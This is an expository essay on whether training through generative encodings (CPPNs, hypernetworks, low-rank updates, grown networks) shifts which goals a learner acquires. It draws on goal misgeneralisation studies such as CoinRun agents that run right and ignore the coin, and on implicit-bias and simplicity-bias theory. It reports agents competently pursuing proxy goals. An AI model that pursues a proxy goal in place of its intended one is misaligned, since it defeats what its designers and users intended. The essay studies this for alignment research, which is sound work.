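# Does Searching over Compressed Generative Encodings Change Which Goals a Learner Acquires?

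## What is a generative encoding, and what is a learner's goal?

An artificial neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training is a search for weights that score well on some measure. Usually the search adjusts every weight separately, which is called a direct encoding. It can instead adjust a generator, a different and usually much smaller object from which a fixed procedure produces the weights. This is called a generative (or indirect) encoding. A genome encodes a brain in a similar way, since it is far too short to list the brain's connections. Engineers have studied generative encodings for several decades, mostly in neuroevolution, which uses evolutionary algorithms to find neural networks. They have mainly asked whether such encodings make the search faster or the networks better. Much less work has examined whether the encoding also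 changes what a trained system comes to pursue.

Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, written as one list θ. A direct search has 10,000 numbers to set. A generative search might have a list z of only 100 numbers, and a fixed map G that computes the weights from them:

θ = G(z)

The search proposes a z, G computes the weights θ from it, and the network runs with those weights. The search then uses the network's score to choose how to change z. The compression ratio, the number of weights produced divided by the number of parameters searched, is 100.

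If G is smooth, its outputs fill at most a 100-dimensional surface in the 10,000-dimensional space of possible networks, so the search cannot reach most networks. Changing one number in z can also move thousands of weights at once, so the networks it can reach have different neighbours than in a direct search. A small step Δz moves the weights by approximately J Δz, where J is the 10,000-by-100 matrix of derivatives of the weights with respect to z. Gradient descent on the weights would move them along −g, where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights, while gradient descent on z moves them approximately along −J Jᵀ g. The matrix J Jᵀ stretches some directions of change and removes others, whether or not they are useful for the task.

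The finished network is of the same kind either way. As *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) points out, both routes solve the same task with the same architecture once training is over. Anyone could save the 10,000 weights, delete G and z, and have a network with exactly the same behaviour. So an effect of the encoding on goals has to run through which θ the search finds. (If training resumes later, it matters again whether the changes go to z or to θ.)

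### Families of generator

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small network that takes coordinates and returns a value. Kenneth Stanley proposed it in *Compositional pattern producing networks* (2007) as an abstraction of biological development that leaves out growth, since the CPPN computes each part of a pattern independently of the others. Its nodes apply different functions, such as a Gaussian, which makes a pattern symmetric, or a sine wave, which makes it repeat. Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009) used CPPNs to encode neural networks in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks*. Their method, HyperNEAT, gives every neuron a position in space. The CPPN takes the coordinates of two neurons, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and returns the weight of the connection from the first to the second. The method produced working networks with over eight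 million connections. Gauci and Stanley (2010) explain in *Autonomous Evolution of Topographic Regularities in Artificial Neural Networks* that neurons in a direct encoding have no location, so the search must discover a regular pattern one connection at a time. Some later variants also use the CPPN's output to determine where the neurons go, as *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) describes.

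A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. Gradient descent can train it by passing the error back through the main network into the generator. The first demonstration in *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) generated one layer of 12,544 weights for a network that reads handwritten digits. The layer's code was four numbers, and the generator that expanded it had 4,240 parameters. Test accuracy was 99.24%, against 99.28% for conventional training. Because the search had to find the generator's parameters as well as the code, the compression ratio was about 3. Ha and colleagues also built a dynamic version that recomputes a recurrent network's weights at every time step, so the generator is still needed after training.

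Other generators imitate growth. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) uses a genome of 54 numbers that control how simulated chemicals spread, when cells divide and how connections extend. One such genome grew a single cell into a controller with 7 neurons and 13 connections. The genome has more numbers than the network has connections, so an encoding can be generative without compressing anything. *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi, 2023) introduces Neural Developmental Programs, in which a second neural network guides growth through local communication alone. L-systems model development more abstractly, using grammar rules that repeatedly replace symbols with longer strings of symbols until the structure is complete.

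A generative encoding can also be a program, which is closely related to a grammar. The textbook chapter *Indirect encodings* describes cellular encoding, in which a tree of instructions ("divide this cell", "negate this connection") builds a network step by step. One small tree builds a network for exclusive-or, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With an added instruction to start again from the top, and a counter, nearly the same program builds networks that compute parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) over many more inputs. The compression ratio has no fixed upper limit because the program hardly grows as the network gets larger.

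The low-rank update is the simplest generator and the one most used with language models, where it is called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It keeps an existing weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so W = W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 100 by 100, a rank-one update has 200 searchable numbers and changes all 10,000 weights. Unlike the other generators, it produces only a change to a network that an earlier search found.

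### Policies and learners

A generator may produce a finished policy, which is a fixed rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. It may also produce a learner, which has initial wiring, a rule for changing that wiring, and perhaps a reward function. The learner's behaviour then develops through experience.

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, ran the same evolutionary search both ways. In one condition it looked for fixed weights. In the other it looked for learning rules, and the network began each lifetime with fresh random weights. At every time step a connection from neuron i to neuron j changed by

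Δw = η (A oᵢ oⱼ + B oᵢ + C oⱼ + D)

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the two neurons' activities and the search had set the five coefficients separately for each connection. The network received no reward signal during its lifetime. On a car-racing task with new tracks the learners scored 872 on average and the fixed policies 711. For a simulated four-legged robot with 12,288 connections, the search had to set 61,440 coefficients, so the description of the learner was five times the size of the network. Producing a learner and compressing a description are separate choices, then, and an experiment that makes both at once cannot tell which of them mattered.

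The same genome can also produce a network that runs with frozen weights or with weights that keep changing in use. Medvid and colleagues tested their grown networks both ways on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. When they doubled gravity mid-run or made the pole ten times heavier, most of the fairly competent networks did better with changing weights. Letting the weights change only from the moment of the disturbance kept 66–69% of the benefit of letting them change throughout.

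The search over reward functions in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, is a more telling case for goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives numerical rewards and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Here, an outer search tries out different reward functions. For each one, an agent spends a lifetime learning to maximise that reward in an environment drawn from some distribution, and a separate fitness function scores the lifetime. The outer search keeps the reward function with the highest expected fitness. Fitness and reward are different functions by design, much as natural selection favours reproduction while animals seek food or explore for its own sake.

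The answer to the title question can therefore depend on what G produces. If G produces a finished policy, whatever the system pursues is already in the weights, so the encoding constrains it directly. If G produces a learner, the encoding constrains the reward function, the starting point and the learning rule, but the final weights also depend on experience and can hold far more detail than z. Even if the generator specifies an excellent reward function, the agent might pursue something else, because training on a reward does not guarantee that the agent adopts it as its goal.

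### Goals as behaviour

Saying that an agent pursues "something else" requires a way to infer its goal from outside. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the agent's behaviour under conditions that differ from training. It distinguishes the intended objective, the reward R that the designers trained on, from the behavioural objective, the reward R′ that the agent appears to optimise in the new conditions. An agent's goal, in this sense, is the reward function that best accounts for its behaviour in those conditions. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent still acts capably there but earns little of R, because it appears to optimise R′ instead. R′ is then a proxy goal, meaning that pursuing it earned almost as much of R as pursuing R directly during training, but does not do so in the new conditions.

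Langosco and colleagues make "capably" and "appears" more precise by comparing two explanations for a recorded path τ. The first is that an agent with some reward function produced it, and the second is that a "device" did, meaning a fixed table of responses with no objective. Averaging over possible reward functions gives the path's probability under the first explanation, p_agt(τ), and averaging over possible devices gives its probability under the second, p_dev(τ). The policy misgeneralises its goal if test reward is low and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. They checked this in a small grid world. Paths that headed reliably for the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. In larger environments the calculation becomes intractable, so the experimenter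 has to guess a proxy goal and devise a situation that would expose it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, broaden the definition to cover any learning system, with or without a reward, even if it does not represent a goal internally. They also narrow it by requiring that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. If tuning would not achieve this, the failure is one of capability.

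The standard example is the 2022 CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which was the first empirical demonstration of goal misgeneralisation. CoinRun is a simple video game with algorithmically generated levels. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, beside the end wall. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, so they could not rely on memorised moves. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

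Randomising the coin's position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it, since such a policy would sometimes hit it by accident. Agents trained only with the coin at the right missed it less often than that, so "run right" describes them well but perhaps not completely.

"Run to the wall" would also fit this behaviour, but a further test distinguished the two descriptions. Each agent had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, even though they were trained on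 the same reward and levels.

A related maze experiment shows that the reward may do little to determine which goal an agent learns. Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose at test between a yellow gem and a red line. Training had given them no reason to prefer colour to shape, yet they chose the gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues conclude that where a proxy is available, the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to find some solutions before others. An encoding is one source of such bias, often suspected to be a preference for simple solutions, and could affect goals in this way. The CoinRun experiments do not test this, since all the agents had the same convolutional architecture. Convolution reuses one small set of weights across the whole image, so even these ordinary networks were not strictly direct encodings.

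### What experiments measure

In this literature, words such as "robust" and "generalises" refer to at least three properties of a system: performing well in new situations, pursuing the intended goal in those situations, and keeping its existing goal after more training or another change to the system itself.

Shah and colleagues show the difference between the first two in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, the agent lost its competence: it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal, skilfully following the bot even though it kept incurring penalties.

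Keeping a goal is another separate matter, and it isn't always desirable. In another of their experiments, an agent that never stopped learning earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. As its skill improved, it cut down all the trees in most of its environments, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It began to leave trees standing only after further learning. If its first goal had been stable, it would have remained in the treeless environments it had created.

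Most experiments that compare encodings measured only performance. Stuy and Weddington (2026), in *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution*, evolved networks that gather food in a simulated world, some from L-system grammars and some from a direct matrix of connections. In the original world, the best grammar-built networks collected 3,802 items on average and the direct ones 1,388. In an unfamiliar maze, they collected 2,455 and 422, or 65% and 30% of their original scores. But half of the direct populations never became competitive even in the original world, so part of the gap in the maze comes from networks that already performed poorly. Food was also both the basis for selection and the measure of performance. A network that seeks food and one that follows walls could both do well in a maze where food lies along the walls. Distinguishing them would require a maze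 with the food away from the walls.

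## Why might the encoding change which goal is learned?

When a proxy goal and the intended goal earn the same reward in training, the reward cannot determine which one a learner acquires. The encoding might influence this because its generator limits which networks the search can reach, changes how much of the search space leads to each network, and changes the path the search takes from its starting point.

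### Reach and share of the search space

Suppose each of a network's 10,000 weights is either +1 or −1. A direct encoding then has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings, one for each possible network, so a random setting produces any given network with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A generator with 100 binary numbers has only 2¹⁰⁰ settings, so it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ networks, and all the others have probability zero. Each network it can produce has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or more if several settings produce it.

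If a generator can produce only some controllers, it can rule out a goal altogether. In a game like CoinRun, where agents learned to run right instead of going to the coin, a generator might make the controller mirror-symmetric, so that flipping the scene from left to right always flips the chosen move. This generator cannot produce an agent that always runs right. It can still produce one that goes to the coin, because flipping the scene also moves the coin to the other side. But it can also produce one that keeps running the way it is facing, which would also have worked in training. The symmetry therefore removes one proxy but may leave others. Another generator might be unable to express the intended goal, and then no amount of training would produce it.

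If the generator can express both goals, which one is learned may depend on how much of the search space produces each. A search that tried random settings until one fitted the training data would learn each goal with probability equal to its share of the settings that fit. Training does not sample settings at random, so these shares matter only to the extent that real searches resemble random sampling.

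*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient descent with choosing at random among all the weight settings that label every training image correctly. The experiments used small image classifiers with binary weights, about 76,000 of them in the basic network. The researchers used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how common each level of test accuracy is among those settings. A random choice would almost certainly land near the most common level. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, that level was 28.5% for the basic network, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally shrank with more data in the other comparisons too.

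The path explains a lot when there is little data, and the shares explain more as data accumulate. Pakman and colleagues did not vary the encoding, and they measured accuracy, not the features that produced it. For goals, the relevant dataset size is probably the number of examples that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, which can be close to zero even in a huge training set. If so, the choice between goals resembles their smallest datasets, where the path mattered most.

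### How the generator changes the path

As before, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and J contains the derivatives of the weights with respect to z. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀg, so a step of size η is Δz = −η Jᵀg. If the step is small, it moves the weights by approximately

Δθ = J Δz = −η J Jᵀ g

*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression* (2024) derives the same expression for infinitesimal steps. This expression differs from the one for a direct search only in the matrix J Jᵀ.

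A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ is a proxy feature and x₂ is the intended one. In every training example both features equal 1 and the correct output is 1, so the loss is

L = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)²

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only the proxy, and (0, 1) uses only the intended feature. Both weights start at zero.

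In a direct search, both weights have the same gradient, θ₁ + θ₂ − 1, so they grow at the same rate and stop at (0.5, 0.5).

If the search instead adjusts z₁ and z₂, with θ₁ = 2z₁ and θ₂ = 0.5z₂, then J has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal. J Jᵀ therefore has 4 and 0.25, and θ₁ grows 16 times as fast as θ₂. The search ends at (16/17, 1/17), or about (0.94, 0.06). Swapping the two scales gives (0.06, 0.94). All three models have zero training loss, but on a new example with the intended feature but not the proxy, the direct model outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0.06 and 0.94.

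Nothing was compressed here. Two searchable numbers produce two weights, so the compression ratio is 1, and every pair of weights is still within reach. The model's reliance on the proxy changed only because the search took a different path. (Reliance on a feature is not yet a goal, but an agent that estimated reward mainly from the proxy feature would be likely to seek it out.)

The search ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point, measured in z. It ends at (0.94, 0.06) because getting there moves z to about (0.47, 0.12), a distance of 0.49, while reaching (0.5, 0.5) would mean moving z to (0.25, 1), a distance of about 1.03. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) presents a theorem that generalises this. Under suitable conditions, a linear model trained by gradient descent through a generator converges to the closest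 perfect fit, where the generator and the starting point determine what counts as close.

If G is not linear, J changes as z changes, and a feature with a small advantage can end up producing all of the output. Jacobs and colleagues discuss an encoding in which each weight is the product of two searchable numbers. From some starting points, searching over these numbers approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, whereas a direct search that starts at zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the proxy feature is slightly stronger than the intended one and equals 1.1 in every training example. The fit found by the direct search gets 55% of its output from the proxy, while the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights gets all of it from the proxy. This encoding has twice as many searchable numbers as weights, so compression again does not explain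 the difference.

The optimiser also matters. Sign descent moves every searchable number by the same amount at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. In the two-weight example with scales of 2 and 0.5, it ends at (0.8, 0.2), whereas gradient descent ends at (0.94, 0.06). The closest-fit theorem does not apply to sign descent, which Jacobs and colleagues use as a stand-in for Adam, a very common optimiser. Evolutionary search follows no gradient, but mutations of equal size in z₁ and z₂ would still move θ₁ four times as far as θ₂.

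*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of smooth encodings, gradient descent on z is equivalent to running a different optimiser, mirror descent, on the weights. It also proves that every such mirror descent is equivalent to gradient descent under some encoding. An experiment that changes both the encoding and the optimiser therefore cannot show which change affected the result.

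Larger networks show a similar sensitivity to scale. Doubling a feature in the input has the same effect as setting θ₁ = 2z₁, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied feature scale this way in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Their datasets had a core feature that matched the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was at most as reliable. When the two were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large but right only 85% of the time, the networks relied on it more than the data justified. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

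Linear models had little bias in these experiments. This is consistent with the two-weight example, because the two features often disagreed in Hermann and colleagues' datasets, so the data favoured one particular linear fit. In the example the features never disagree, so the search alone determines which fit the model learns.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, describe the path of training using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns of outputs that the network learns independently of one another. When the kernel stays constant, the error along the i-th pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate, λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.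 In a dataset of birds where 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water, the patterns with large eigenvalues depended on the background. Lim and colleagues also proved that, in linear networks, such shortcuts can still strongly influence the output after training converges.

A generator changes this kernel. Let F be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the weights with respect to z. The kernel is F Fᵀ in a direct search and F J Jᵀ Fᵀ in a search over z. A generator could therefore raise the eigenvalue of the intended feature or of the shortcut.

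### The cost of a goal in bits

A goal's share of the search space can also be expressed as a length in bits. If a fraction 2⁻⁴⁰ of a generator's settings produce networks with a certain goal, picking out that goal takes 40 bits. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a general correspondence of this kind, in which a shorter description means a higher probability.

Trained networks tend to fit their data with simple functions, which researchers call simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain it through data compression. Suppose that someone wants to send the labels of a dataset to a person who already has the inputs. The sender can first transmit a model p that predicts the labels, and then whatever extra information the recipient needs to recover them exactly. Leaving out a cost that is the same for every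 model, the ideal choice is the model that minimises

L(p) + N · KL

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and N is the number of training examples. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits the sender needs per example because the model's predictions differ from the true probabilities. The first term is fixed and the second grows with N, so a simple model can have the lower total when there are few examples, but a more accurate model eventually has the lower total as N grows.

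Suppose that a model which follows the proxy goal takes 40 bits to describe and costs 0.05 extra bits per example, because the proxy occasionally fails in training. A model that follows the intended goal takes 100 bits and has no extra cost. The totals are 40 + 0.05N and 100. They are equal when N is

N* = (difference in bits) / (excess cost per example) = (100 − 40) / 0.05 = 1,200

Below 1,200 examples the learner prefers the proxy, and above that it prefers the intended goal. Changing the encoding changes the two lengths and therefore moves the crossover:

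| Encoding | Proxy goal | Intended goal | N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoding | 40 bits | 100 bits | 1,200 |
| Generator that shortens the intended goal | 40 bits | 55 bits | 300 |
| Generator that shortens the proxy and lengthens the intended goal | 20 bits | 140 bits | 2,400 |

With 1,000 examples, only the learner with the first of these generators learns the intended goal, although all three are trained on the same data. The formula also shows that more data cannot help if the proxy never fails in training. The excess term is then zero, so a learner for which the proxy starts out shorter than the intended goal keeps the proxy.

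The lengths depend on the encoding because a description is always in some language. This is true even of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. By the invariance theorem, switching from one universal programming language to another changes these lengths by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But the constant can be much larger than the difference in length between two goals. If the translator takes 500 bits, the proxy and the intended goal could take 40 and 100 bits in one language and 300 and 150 in another. Sterkenburg notes that for one given sequence, the choice of machine can make a difference of any size. Most generators are not universal languages, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and a goal that a generator cannot express has infinite length.

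With enough data, a learner that only has to predict should still overcome a poor choice of language, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never collect that data. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) examines AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. AIXI does not explore enough to correct a bad starting assumption, so the bias from its programming language can last indefinitely. The paper constructs languages that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

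According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), the common practice of keeping weights small already strongly biases a direct encoding toward algorithmically simple functions. A generator therefore changes which functions count as simple, rather than adding a simplicity bias to a search that had none.

### Do trained networks switch as predicted?

Marty and colleagues tested the compression account on small pictures of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green. The network had to decide whether the digit was at least five. The pictures came from two environments. In one, green went with the label for low digits and red with the label for high digits, and in the other the colours were reversed. In some experiments, the last column of pixels held a watermark identifying the picture's environment.

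To estimate L(p) for a feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative, and added up the extra loss before the networks converged. By this measure, a feature has a short description if a network can learn it from few examples. They then trained new networks on all the features at once, using datasets of many sizes. To test how much each network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature across the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell.

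In one experiment, three quarters of the pictures of digits came from the same environment, so colour predicted the label 75% of the time, while shape predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, but with more data they switched to shape, which also works in new environments.

Another experiment produced the opposite result. The two environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself, and 15% of the labels were flipped, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. A network could predict every label correctly by using the watermark to identify the environment and then reading the label from the colour, but this required memorising 100 random patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermark as the data grew. More data made them less robust, because the memorised watermarks would not help in a new environment.

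Across experiments with varying amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump. The prediction was also not fully independent of the result, because the estimates of L(p) came from training networks on the same features one at a time. The correlation shows that the speed at which a network learns each feature alone predicts which feature it uses when it has several.

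Marty and colleagues used only small, fully connected classifiers and did not vary the encoding, but they note that L(p) depends on the prior knowledge the learning algorithm contains. A generator that made shapes easier to learn than colours should therefore make the first switch happen earlier. In the watermark experiment, a small generator might even have an advantage, because 100 random patterns have no regularity that would let it describe them briefly. These are inferences from the theory, and repeating the experiment with different encodings could check them.

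Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found a similar progression in agents, where it comes closer to being a change of goal. Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Roughly, it is low when a large volume of nearby weight settings does almost as well as the current one. An idealised Bayesian learner prefers the policy with the smallest value of

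n · regret + λ log n

where n is the number of episodes and regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return. A simple policy with more regret can win until n reaches a critical size n*, at which n*/log n* equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. This resembles the earlier crossover, except that the price of complexity now grows slowly with the amount of data.

The agent was a mouse in an 11-by-11 grid that earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger one for reaching it sooner. In the setting that Elliott and colleagues examined most closely, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and placed randomly in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to take a direct route to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, it learned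 to head straight for the cheese. Each change came fairly abruptly after a long plateau. Over 25 training runs, the average estimates of λ in the three phases were about 28, 126 and 329.

If training had stopped in the middle phase, the agent would have competently pursued the corner. Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation is arguably an example of this, in which the learner favours a simpler policy over the intended one at the current amount of data. The reward also affected how long the early phases lasted. When delays reduced the reward only slightly, the agents took longer to stop wandering up and left, as the formula predicts, because a smaller difference in regret means a larger n*.

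The formula describes the idealised learner, and its exact relation to gradient descent is still unknown, so the experiment supports the order of the phases more than any particular value of n*. All the agents had the same architecture and encoding. A different encoding would not necessarily change λ. The rescaling in the two-weight example changed where gradient descent ended up but not λ, because a smooth, one-to-one change of variables preserves λ. A generator with fewer numbers than the network, or one that produces the same network from many settings, can also change λ.

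### Which goal has the shorter description?

There is a general argument that proxy goals usually have shorter encodings than the intended goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that many more proxy goals than faithful versions of the intended goal are compatible with good performance in training. With so many proxies, several are likely to be simpler than any faithful version. Those that refer directly to the system's inputs can be especially short. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that simpler proxies can be a problem even if the training data make only the intended behaviour optimal, because a rule of thumb that works on most examples may need fewer effective parameters.

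This argument applies to proxies as a group and does not measure any lengths. Which goal is shorter in a particular case still depends on the generator. In an encoding that works with coordinates, as a CPPN does, "go to the top-left corner" could be very short, because the corner never moves. Going to the cheese requires comparing the positions of two things that both vary. Convolution reduces that difference, since the network does not have to learn separately what cheese looks like in each of 121 places. (The agents in the cheese experiment had 15 convolutional layers, and they still went for the corner first.)

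*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang et al., 2025) showed that a designer can shift such preferences without changing the training data. The experiments varied only the activation function, which each neuron applies to the sum of its inputs. Most networks use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and earlier research had traced much of the simplicity bias to it. An outer search adjusted the activation function's shape, an inner loop trained networks from scratch with each candidate, and the outer search kept changes that improved performance on held-out data.

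For image classification, the outer search found no activation function much better than ReLU. It found better ones for predicting numerical values, for data in tables and for arithmetic, where a small change in the input can abruptly change the correct answer. Networks using these better activation functions generally learned more complex functions. On 22 arithmetic tasks, a single learned activation function averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. A stronger preference for simplicity, from any encoding, would have hurt performance on these tasks.

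Teney and colleagues also trained networks on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative at test time. One learned activation function shifted the networks towards the photograph and another towards the digit. Like a generator, an activation function changes how the searchable numbers translate into behaviour, and here that was enough to change which of two equally predictive features the network used. The effect was partly temporary, since networks that trained for long enough came to rely mainly on the digit again.

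The outer search could find the function that favoured photographs only because it had held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label. The training data lacked this information. The same applies to a generator, because compression favours whichever goal is shorter in the generator's language, and that may well be the proxy. The intended goal will be shorter only if information about it enters the language from somewhere, such as the designer's knowledge or an outer search over situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour.

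## Do generated networks generalise better than directly searched ones?

Most generators are built on the assumption that a good network's weights follow some pattern. This may help a generated network perform well in situations absent from its training if the task shares that pattern, but it hurts performance if the task doesn't. Many of the experiments that compare generated and directly searched networks date from 2011 to 2013 and used at most a few thousand weights. Later work, up to 2026, added larger networks and other kinds of generator. Nearly all of it measured performance in new situations, and only two of the experiments below come close to measuring a goal.

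### Smooth weights

Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez (2012), in *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution*, assumed that neighbouring weights tend to have similar values. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so JPEG can store the picture as a sum of slow waves and discard most of the rapid ones. The encoding treats a weight matrix the same way.

Evolution searches over a short list of numbers, the coefficients of the slowest waves. The decoder puts them in one corner of an array as large as the weight matrix, ordered from slow to rapid, and fills the rest of the array with zeros. It then applies an inverse cosine transform, which adds the waves together, and reads off the resulting values as weights. For a single row of N weights, numbered from k = 0, the formula is

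wₖ = (1/√N) · (c₀ + 2 Σ cₙ cos[πn(k + ½)/N])

where the sum runs over n from 1 to N − 1. The coefficient c₀ sets the general level of the row, c₁ adds a slope, and later coefficients add finer detail. With four weights, c₀ = c₁ = 1 and the other coefficients at zero, the weights are 1.42, 0.88, 0.12 and −0.42. Changing c₁ tilts the whole row at once. No values of c₀ and c₁ alone can produce a row that alternates between 1 and −1, which needs the more rapid waves. With all N coefficients the encoding can produce any row, so the number of coefficients controls how irregular the network can be.

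The task was to control a simulated octopus arm floating in water so that its tip touched a target. The arm had ten compartments with three muscles each. A network with 32 neurons and 3,680 weights received 82 numbers describing the arm's position and motion, and controlled every muscle. Each controller was tested from three starting positions, with the arm at −90°, 0° and 90°, and scored higher for reaching the target quickly. With the weights encoded as 20 coefficients, a compression ratio of 184, the search reached a score of 0.75 after 455 evaluations, more than 11 times faster than a direct search over all the weights. With ten coefficients, it did worse than direct search.

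Koutník and colleagues then started the arm at −45° and 45°, positions not used during evolution. They took the best controller from each of 20 runs and compared the median scores. Controllers generated from 160 or 320 coefficients did about as well as directly searched ones, but varied less between runs. Those generated from 40 or 80 did better, and those generated from 20 did best, scoring nearly as high as they had from the original positions.

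Part of this gap may come from unequal progress in training. On the network with 3,680 weights, direct search used more than 5,000 of its 6,000 permitted evaluations to reach 0.75. A second test is less affected by this problem because it included a smaller network, with 728 weights, on which all the encodings finished with similar scores. This test changed the arm's length from ten compartments to lengths between three and 20. At the original length the direct controllers were slightly better on average, but even small changes in length reduced their performance more than that of the generated controllers. However, this test has a weakness in how it resized the direct networks. A longer arm has more inputs and so needs a larger weight matrix. The decoder can produce one from the same coefficients, but a direct network has no natural way to grow, so the experimenters converted its weights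 into coefficients and resized those. This procedure suits smooth matrices, and the directly evolved matrices were much less smooth than the generated ones.

The layout of the coefficients also mattered. Koutník and colleagues reached a ratio of 184 by arranging them in four dimensions, so that two weights counted as neighbours if they concerned adjacent compartments or muscles of the same compartment. A three-dimensional layout for the smaller network gave no advantage over direct search. The smoothness assumption helps only if the designer uses knowledge of the task to choose the right neighbours.

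The octopus arm task provides little evidence about which goals a controller learns. The 82 inputs describe only the arm, so a controller cannot perceive the target and could not follow the target if it moved. A controller that generalises well on this task has learned a movement that works from more starting positions.

### Tasks with exceptions

Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2011), in *On The Performance Of Indirect Encoding Across The Continuum Of Regularity*, compared HyperNEAT, the CPPN-based encoding, with two direct encodings on three problems whose regularity they varied. Earlier comparisons had mostly used highly regular tasks, or tasks whose regularity nobody had measured. In all three problems, HyperNEAT's advantage grew as the problem became more regular. Its solutions also generalised better, but its bias toward regular networks hurt its performance when a good solution needed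 exceptions.

The simplest problem, in which evolution has to reproduce a target network's weights, shows why. The experimenter decides what percentage of those weights share a single value and what percentage are random. Helms and Clune (2017) repeated this problem in *Improving HybrID* with a target of 81 weights. When all the weights were equal, HyperNEAT matched them within a few generations. With random weights mixed in, it captured the shared value early and then nearly stopped improving. It could make exceptions only by adding nodes to the CPPN. After 2,000 generations the median CPPN had 86 nodes to produce 81 weights, so the encoding no longer compressed anything.

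HybrID, which Clune and colleagues introduced for such cases, runs HyperNEAT first and then switches to direct search. In Helms and Clune's version, the program writes out the weights after 500 generations, discards the CPPN and then evolves each weight separately. Across all the targets with some irregularity, the median error was 0.0229 for HybrID and 0.2115 for HyperNEAT alone. The final error was almost the same whether 90% of the weights shared a value or none did.

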